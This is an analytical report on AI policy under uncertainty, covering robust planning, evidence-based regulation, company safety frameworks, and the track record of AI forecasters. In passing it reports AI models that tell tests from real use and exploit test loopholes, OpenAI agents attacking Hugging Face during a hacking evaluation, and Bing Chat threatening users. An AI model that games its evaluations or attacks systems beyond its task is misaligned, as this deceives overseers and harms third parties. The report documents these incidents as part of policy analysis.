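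Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply. An analyst could test a plan against a range of forecasts, each of which gives its own probabilities to the possible futures. If the evidence is too thin to support any single forecast, none is correct, and weighting them doesn't mean guessing which is right. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade. RAND's researchers themselves often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails when the analyst counts futures instead of forecasts, because exactly one future will happen.

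A more practical reply is that analysts can ignore the scores and use the futures to find a plan's weaknesses. They were able to discover that three conditions together would ruin the water plan without having the right number of dry futures in the sample, as long as there were enough to reveal the pattern. The agency could then consider how seriously to take those conditions.

An early RAND study of climate policy compared a carbon tax with a combination of taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures. It then mapped which policy was better at different probabilities of severe damage from climate change and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about how new technologies spread. The combination was better if both probabilities were moderate or high. Readers who disagreed about the probabilities could use the same map to see which policy was better under their own estimates.

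Analysts can also defend their choice of futures by searching for omitted ones that would overturn the result. But they can search only the futures their model can represent, which is a serious limit for AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes testing AI safety strategies in hundreds of plausible futures. The water agency could run such tests because engineers know roughly how rainfall becomes water supply. Nobody has a comparable model of how a law would change what AI developers do, or whether their systems would stay under control.

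Without such a model, planners have to rely on a few scenarios and their own judgement. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to faster progress. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites the OECD's conclusion that the evidence can't rule out any of them. This is a good reason to consider every scenario, but it doesn't settle how much a government should sacrifice in one to do better in another.

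### AI policies that might pass the test

The best evidence that some AI policies are robust is that people with very different forecasts support them. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, published a joint essay in Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon far surpasses people. The joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, gives the three authors' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can as 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

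Both groups nevertheless want developers to report on their safety measures and incidents, and to let independent auditors examine their systems. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, and want governments to hire people who understand the technology. They agree that AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that companies need ways to control AI even if it doesn't share people's goals.

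These measures would understandably appeal to both sides. Government experts could help regulate ordinary AI products if progress is slow, and might notice danger in time if it is fast. Incident reports would be useful in either case. Better computer security is another good option because it also protects against human criminals and hostile states, though Sarma and colleagues would adjust security measures to what AI systems can actually do.

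However, the essay doesn't estimate how much good any of these measures would do. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so he doesn't think they are enough. In terms of the table, the two groups agree that the shared measures are worth having but disagree about whether their value would be 7 or 3 if AI arrived soon.

Some preparations may also take too long. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AI that can do most economically valuable work within one to four years. If they are right, this AI may arrive before much of the preparation recommended in the RAND report is finished. Sarma and colleagues consider this a reason to hurry, which is fair for measures that a government can introduce quickly. But a new agency that needs five years to hire and train its staff would not be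 ready if AI arrived that soon, which is when the agency would be needed most.

A long pause in AI development doesn't look robust. If a disaster is near and researchers use the time well, the pause could be worth almost any sacrifice. If AI is a normal technology, the pause would delay better medicines and higher productivity for little benefit. Refusing to pause could be just as serious a mistake if a disaster is near, so both choices have a large possible regret, like the early and late plans in the table.

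Spending an entire budget early has a similar problem. It is a good choice if AI arrives soon, but if AI arrives late, the funder will have no money left when it knows much more about which projects work.

The waiting period Amodei proposed is a possible middle option. Its downsides would be far smaller than those of a long pause if the danger turned out to be small. But if the danger is real, the roughly two months that Lifland's group expects it to gain may not help much.

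A guide in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* warns that it is hard to find a "middle ground" between its own view of AI and that of *AI 2027*. A robust plan doesn't need a middle ground, because people who reject each other's forecasts can still support the same law if each group expects the law to do enough good in the future they predict.

### Whether robustness favours the status quo

If a plan has to hold up under every forecast before anyone can act on it, then probably no plan will pass, and the government will continue its current policy even though that policy hasn't passed the test either. Mogensen and Thorstad make a similar point about the RAND climate study. A rule that allowed only policies that were best on every plausible forecast would presumably allow none of the policies in the study.

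The obvious remedy is to test the status quo too. The water agency's existing plan was the first one RAND tested, and it did badly. Ambitious plans can do well in such tests. The Inter-American Development Bank reports that a team tested Costa Rica's three-decade plan to decarbonise its economy in 3,003 possible futures, and that the plan's costs exceeded its benefits in only 21. That doesn't show that it was the best plan available.

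A bias towards modest measures is harder to remove. A law that everyone can accept is likely to be cheap, and politicians who have passed it may feel that they have dealt with the problem. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against concentrating on comfortable futures that only seem probable, and say that preparing for hard cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones. Hiring experts and improving security probably fit that description, but a pause does not, because it is expensive if the hard case never comes.

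The water agency's experience suggests a way to start with modest measures without stopping there. Most of its improvement came from deciding in advance what it would monitor and when it would act. A government could do the same with AI by introducing the cheap measures now and agreeing on what evidence would justify stronger ones. It would need evidence that appears early enough to leave time to act, whereas the water agency could wait five years between checks.

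## The case for rules that gather evidence and respond to it

AI systems improve every few months, while evidence about their dangers builds up slowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no particular policy. Kapoor was one of its writers and Narayanan a senior adviser, so people who distrust forecasts of catastrophe also take the dilemma seriously.

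Rules written early can become outdated. Some governments have set requirements for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers a question, so a threshold based only on training may miss some of the most capable systems. Waiting is also risky, because major laws usually take years to draft and negotiate, and legislators who start only when the harm is obvious will finish long after it has begun.

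When forecasts are disputed, one option is to get better evidence sooner and agree in advance how to respond to it. The evidence is worth paying for only if it could change a decision.

### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. According to thezvi, it would mainly have required anyone who spent $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols. Companies would also have needed a way to turn off models under their control (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Several of California's members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

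In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which seems to mean a study of how fast AI is improving and where it is heading. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he was working with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others to produce one.

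The bill would have supplied some of the evidence Newsom wanted, because it would have required companies to publish their safety protocols. Thezvi finds it hard to see how Newsom could call for safety protocols and veto a bill that mainly required them. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied in a California State Senate press release that voluntary commitments can't be enforced and rarely work out well for the public. He also rejected any suggestion that the bill wasn't based on evidence.

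Newsom's complaint about size is a separate matter, because someone could be convinced that AI is dangerous and still think training cost is a poor way to decide which companies a law should cover.

### Who produces the evidence

"Evidence-based AI policy" became a slogan in the debate over the veto. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found versions of the idea among legislators, investors and academics, including Narayanan and Kapoor. Casper and his coauthors object to relying on the available evidence alone. They argue that it is skewed, so a government that does this will keep overlooking the same kinds of danger.

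Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers learned little from it. Companies are also deeply involved in academic research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which most computer science professors had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

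Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. A developer can train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still describe members of that group in subtly biased ways, which are harder to detect. Many tests meant to measure whether a model is harmless turned out to measure mostly how capable it is. And because most AI researchers come from a few countries, they can miss problems elsewhere. Western work on fairness, for example, concentrates on race and gender and may overlook caste in India.

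The bias that matters most for disputed forecasts is neglecting things that haven't happened yet. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster, which helped persuade engineers to discount warnings before its tenth launch, when it exploded. The nine safe flights were weak evidence of safety, because even if each flight had a 5 percent chance of disaster, there would be a 63 percent chance of nine successes in a row.

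Casper and colleagues expect these biases to hide harms. But Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about who becomes a forecaster also applies to researchers, and it suggests a bias toward overstating them. More and better evidence would help in either case.

### What the tobacco comparison supports

Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside an extract from the congressional letter against SB 1047, with the topics blacked out, and invite readers to guess which is which.

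The comparison with tobacco is weaker than this exercise makes it seem. By 1965 researchers had compared deaths among smokers and non-smokers, so the industry was disputing evidence that already existed. Nobody can make such a comparison for extinction from AI, so someone who asks for evidence of that danger may be asking because they have seen none.

Global warming and ozone depletion are closer parallels, because scientists predicted both before anyone detected them. The predictions gave people a reason to look. But those predictions came from physics and chemistry that other scientists could check, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable theory.

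The historical cases also all involved real dangers. A company with a harmless product would ask for evidence too, so a fair test of the argument would include such cases. The similar wording shows that a demand for evidence can be self-serving, but that doesn't make the demand wrong.

Tobacco and oil companies knew more about the harm their products could do than they told the public. AI developers are also the first to see their own test results and accidents, which is a good reason to require them to disclose what they know, even for someone who expects most of it to be reassuring.

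### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that thin evidence strengthens the case for process rules, because a government that knows less has more need of rules that make developers find things out.

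They propose 15 goals of this kind. A government could set up an institute to study AI risks and make developers register their most advanced systems. Developers would have to assess the risks themselves, get an outside assessment, and report serious incidents. They would also document their security, their computing resources and any procedure for shutting a system down. Other goals include protection for whistleblowers and labels on AI-generated content.

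The table counts how many of the 15 goals each government had met by February 2025, in Casper and colleagues' judgement.

| Government | Met | Partly met or only proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Brazil's score is too high because it counts a bill that only the Senate had passed. None of the seven had met the goal of letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors'.

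That goal matters because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a hazard may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit, and lawyers warn companies about this. A duty to document risks requires companies to write something, but a company could still comply with a few vague pages. Comparing those pages with the documents of more careful competitors would show how little it had disclosed.

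Casper and colleagues answer two objections from industry. They think the burden on companies would be modest, since leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. They also reply to the worry that disclosure would lead to stricter laws, saying this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence is supposed to affect policy.

One of the works Casper and colleagues criticized was a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan. The article argued that policies that commit a government heavily should be based on risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found its proposals too vague to act on, and noted that five of the 17 researchers had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

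By July 2025 Bommasani's group, which still included Narayanan, had become more specific and listed its members' industry ties. It too cited tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings, and wanted governments to speed up the production of evidence. It asked for more public disclosure, testing before release, a record of harms afterwards, and legal protection for outside researchers. Researchers who try to get around a model's safeguards in order to measure them usually break the company's terms of service, and may lose access or face legal action.

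The two groups still disagree on some points. Bommasani's group wants governments to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues reply that estimates of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative. Bommasani's group also warns against relying only on thresholds of training cost or computation to decide when rules apply. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, because the worst likely result is that a few companies do unnecessary paperwork.

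These differences are fairly small for people who began by disagreeing over a slogan. A duty to publish test results stops nobody from building or using a model, so it also comes close to meeting Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for public justification from governments. The disagreement over what to do when the results are bad is harder to resolve.

### How a conditional commitment works

A conditional commitment settles that question in advance by combining a threshold, a test and a promised response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a detailed example, covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

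OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, so a model can cross one before anyone is hurt. For cyberattacks, the lower threshold, High, covers abilities such as automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model reaches the higher threshold, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

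OpenAI then tests for these abilities, starting with automated tests. It sets in advance the scores that should cause concern. If the results are unclear, experts can investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, weighs all the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them.

A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

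Promises like this can attract people who disagree about timelines. Suppose a pause would cost $1 billion. Someone who thinks a model has a 2 percent chance of crossing the threshold in the next three years expects the promise to cost $20 million. Someone who puts the chance at 60 percent thinks the pause will probably be needed. Both can support the promise if they agree that crossing the threshold would justify a pause. Bommasani's group favours such arrangements for this reason.

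Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they set thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. There is little evidence on how well they work in practice.

### OpenAI reaches its own threshold

OpenAI's promise faced its first serious test in August 2026, when the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its framework's Critical level for cyberattack capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also slowed Astra's development, as the framework required.

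Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new requirements, but a significant amount of other work waited.

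On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also taken full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account. By then OpenAI had restarted the large training run. It judged Astra's safeguards good enough and began releasing the model two days later, limiting its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

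OpenAI's framework called for a halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI set stricter requirements and let work that met them continue, which kept its promise on a lenient reading. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until there was a finished standard for Critical models. The framework set no minimum length for a halt and didn't require an outsider's approval to end one.

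In 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still planning the revision. It was deciding what counted as adequate protection for a Critical model when it probably already had one and wanted to release it. Waiting may have been reasonable, since engineers knew far more about such models by then. But a standard written a year earlier would have been harder to fit to the company's plans.

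The framework's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI gave both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and said the cost and delay were great. It might have done much the same without a written promise. By November it was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

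### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and adopted a policy under which it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that the world may be no safer if a careful company stops while an equally capable and less careful one continues. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is when companies are under most pressure to cut corners and a firm promise would be most useful.

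OpenAI's framework has a similar exception with more conditions. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic concluded in August that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Although Anthropic had weakened its pledge, it postponed the main training of its next model in November, while the company that had promised to halt continued some of the work.

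The examples of two companies in one year show that a company can rewrite a promise or decide for itself that it has kept it. The main penalty is embarrassment, and even that depends on outsiders being able to compare what the company wrote with what it did. These examples are too few to show how much such promises matter in general.

### What the new laws require

American states have started to give these promises some legal force. In September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. A company may change its framework, but must publish the new version and explain the change.

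New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which can find what a company's own report omits because the company did not look for it or chose not to write it down.

These laws address several of the gaps that Casper and colleagues found in the United States, and partly answer Wiener's complaint that voluntary commitments are unenforceable. But California lets each company choose its own thresholds and responses, so the state can punish a company for breaking its commitments but can't require it to make stronger ones.

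### When a test is unclear or comes too late

A conditional commitment depends on a reliable test to trigger it, and tests of AI are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and would add costly safeguards if the chance were above 5 percent. Its test wrongly flags one in ten safe models as dangerous. The table shows how the company should revise its estimate after each result, for a good test and for one that dangerous models have learned to pass.

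| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 31% | 6.9% |

With the better test, a clean result brings the chance of danger below 5 percent, so the company can release the model without the extra safeguards. With the worse test, the company should add the safeguards whatever the result, so the test no longer helps it decide. Committing to release the model without safeguards after a clean result on the worse test would be worse than skipping the test and always adding them.

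One reply is to treat an unclear result as an alarm. OpenAI tightened its controls over Astra more than three weeks before it confirmed that the model was Critical. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This approach is safer, but it causes more false alarms, which make the promise harder for sceptics to accept. If one in ten safe models sets off the alarm, the person who expected the $1 billion pause to cost $20 million should now expect it to cost about $118 million.

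Another reply is to require a safety case, in which the developer has to argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, so the absence of an alarm isn't enough. OpenAI has introduced safety cases since the Hugging Face attack. They put the burden of proof on the party with the most information, but somebody still has to judge the argument, and at OpenAI that is mostly OpenAI itself. The independent evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies would help judge these arguments.

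Tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability, before any decision about release. A government that requires more testing therefore has to make sure the testing is secure. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors them much more widely. In August, it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

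Even a secure and accurate test can come too late if abilities improve quickly. The usual remedy is a lower threshold that gives warning of the higher one. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026 and declared Astra Critical in September. Seven months may be long enough for a company to redesign its safeguards, but few legislatures could write and pass a law in that time.

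Lawmakers who want a response ready when a warning comes have to agree on it beforehand, and their forecasts will affect where they set the threshold that triggers it. Someone who expects dangerous abilities to develop gradually can accept a threshold close to the danger, while someone who expects a sudden jump will want a much lower one, which would stop models that the first person considers safe.

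## How accurate AI forecasts have been, and who uses them

Lawmakers setting such a threshold need to know how far to trust the people forecasting AI. The fullest record of forecasters' accuracy comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, co-founded the institute.

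### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. They discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them. The organisers offered money for persuasive written arguments as well as for accuracy.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the long-range questions they rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the other participants would forecast. Participants do best by looking for the truth if they all expect the others to do so, but someone who merely knows the prevailing opinion can earn the same reward.

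The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9 percent and 1 percent. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups differed most on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, so two experts could easily differ by more than the two groups' medians did.

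Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. A funder deciding only where to put the next grant would have received the same advice from both.

The 3 percent figure may not represent AI experts in general. About 42 percent of all the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone.

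### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants argued for four months and had a financial incentive to persuade each other, yet neither side moved the other much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were impartially weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views and felt freer to do so when no result would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

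The format may have contributed. Participants debated in written comments, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the original reasoning was mostly forgotten. Another would have preferred calls.

But a smaller project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, had much the same result. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. They found some, but neither side moved much towards the other during the study.

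### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the results AI later achieved. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

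| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. One superforecaster later wrote that many of the others had taken the recent advances for the same kind of hype that had previously led to disappointment with AI.

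The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, although they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer on AI and further off on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

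Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. Many of the questions suited these methods because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend. A government that wants a short-range forecast of something with plenty of past data may therefore not need a panel of experts, but it can't forecast extinction this way because there is no trend to extend.

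### The expert panel of 2025–26

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. *Introducing LEAP* describes the project, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The repeated surveys let the institute see whether forecasters learn from their mistakes.

Experts were still underestimating AI in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent.

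The benchmark had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. The previous four leading models had each solved one, but between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no AI system had solved before. The forecast was still wrong, but by less than the benchmark scores suggest.

The panel made a similar error in spring 2026, when it forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long the work takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, compared with the 1.5 hours AI had reached when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting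 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes. AI had made most of the progress the panel expected by the end of the year with more than seven months left.

The same survey used a strict definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A commercial system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the 2050 date depends on that assumption, the experts' median answers imply a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent), rather than 50 percent.

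Panelists have raised their expectations somewhat. In summer 2025, the most common view among superforecasters was that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as credit cards, but nine months later the most common comparison was electricity. Most individuals had changed their estimates only a little, and 11 percent of participants had lowered theirs by more than a point on the ten-point scale.

Such results need careful reading. In an earlier wave, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually judge each one closest to the truth. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected this after readers objected. The two can differ, because someone certain that 60 percent of the panel will choose the middle scenario would answer 60 percent for it, despite being sure that it will be the panel's most common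 choice.

### Where forecasters expected too much

Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, agrees that most forecasters have substantially underestimated how fast AI's abilities improve. But in *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"* he names an exception: uplift studies, which are experiments that measure how much better people do at a task with AI's help. Forecasters can underestimate how well AI will do on tests without underestimating how much it will help people, because people still have to ask the right questions, notice errors and do whatever the AI can't.

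Some forecasters have also decided that they expected general AI too soon. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*. Metaculus also moved its dates later over 2025–26. Nobody knows yet which date was closest, but a policy tied to any one of them would have needed revising within months.

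The record so far also makes forecasters look more cautious than they may turn out to be, because a forecast that is too slow is proved wrong as soon as AI reaches the milestone, as a forecast of Olympiad gold in 2035 was by July 2025. A forecast that AI will automate most office work by 2030 can't be proved wrong until 2030, and most of the boldest forecasts about AI are similarly untested. This doesn't excuse the misses on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, since those questions had fixed dates and forecasters could have erred in either direction.

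### From milestones to catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no connection in the tournament between how accurate participants' short-range forecasts were and how high they estimated long-range risk. Knowing who best predicted AI's test scores therefore gives governments little help in judging how dangerous AI is. A connection could still exist, because luck has a large effect on scores over 38 questions, and many of these had nothing to do with AI.

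One commenter on the tournament noticed that some forecasters who had done especially well in another contest, including the group Samotsvety, put the risk from AI higher than the typical superforecaster did. The commenter warned that the sample was tiny and that people who already worry about AI are more likely to notice such a pattern.

The AI results favour the experts' view of how fast AI improves. Each of the four results in the table favours the experts over the superforecasters by between 2 and 4 to 1, which is the ratio between the two columns. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but much the same progress in AI lies behind all of them, so the fair combined figure is closer to that of a single result.

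Speed is only part of the disagreement. A forecast of extinction from AI depends on how likely very powerful AI is to arrive and how likely it is to kill everyone if it does. Superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about 0.23 percent in general, and 1 percent if AGI or something equally transformative arrives by 2070. If almost all the danger comes from AI of this kind, these medians imply that the superforecasters gave it only about a 23 percent chance of arriving by 2070.

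Suppose AI's progress now convinces them that such AI will certainly arrive. Their estimate would rise to 1 percent, which could change their minds about any measure with a decision threshold between 0.23 and 1 percent. That would still be a third of the AI experts' 3 percent, which would presumably rise too if the experts took the arrival of such AI for granted. The rest of the gap is about whether people could keep control of it, and a maths score provides little evidence about that. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score, so a record on milestones can help a government choose whom to believe about the speed of AI progress but helps much less with the danger.

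### The argument for ending the funding

An accurate forecast can also fail to improve decisions. Marcus, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and improved few decisions as a result. Other programmes, by contrast, had got hens out of cages or protected families from malaria.

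Marcus compares forecasting to cryptocurrency, a tool whose enthusiasts look for problems it might solve. He thinks forecasting survives in the movement partly because it is fun and lets clever people prove others wrong. If forecasts were valuable, he would expect funders to hire forecasters to answer important questions, but most of the money went to websites, software and research. He accepts that forecasting may once have been a reasonable bet, but hits-based giving also requires funders to stop funding bets that fail.

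It is uncertain how much funders have spent on forecasting. *Forecasting is not overrated*, a reply by a defender of forecasting sites, puts Coefficient Giving's share at about $50 million over almost a decade. The reply calls this $10 million a year, but it is closer to $5 million. A commenter on Marcus's post reported that the grantmaker's Forecasting Fund gave $15.9 million in 2025. Another commenter thought that forecasting received perhaps $10 million a year of the money meant for AI and the long-term future, and only if one counted projects such as *AI 2027* and METR. Marcus had to withdraw a claim that the Swift Centre, a British forecasting consultancy, had received millions.

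Some of the critics' comparisons, such as the one with bed nets, are also unfair. Most of this money came from budgets for AI and other long-term risks, so without forecasting it would probably have gone to other work on those risks. A staff member at Founders Pledge, which advises donors and has funded forecasting, thought it was too early to judge results but agreed that people were more enthusiastic about forecasting than the evidence justified.

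### What the defenders can show

Rosenberg replied that much of his institute's influence is confidential. The table separates claims outsiders can check from those they must take on trust. It includes a claim from the Swift Centre's director, who also answered Marcus.

| Claimed influence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| The 2022 tournament helped prompt Open Philanthropy's call for better AI benchmarks | The call cites the tournament, but how much the tournament mattered is private |
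| Policy reports and newspapers use the institute's research | The citations, in the International AI Safety Report and *The Economist*, among others |
| The institute has given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and other agencies | Little about what the agencies did with them |
| The institute's work informed AI companies' rules on safeguards for more capable models | Nothing, because the details are confidential |
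| The institute advised senior US national security officials | Nothing, for the same reason |
| The Swift Centre is advising a British minister's team on a central policy | Nothing, because the director names neither the minister nor the policy |

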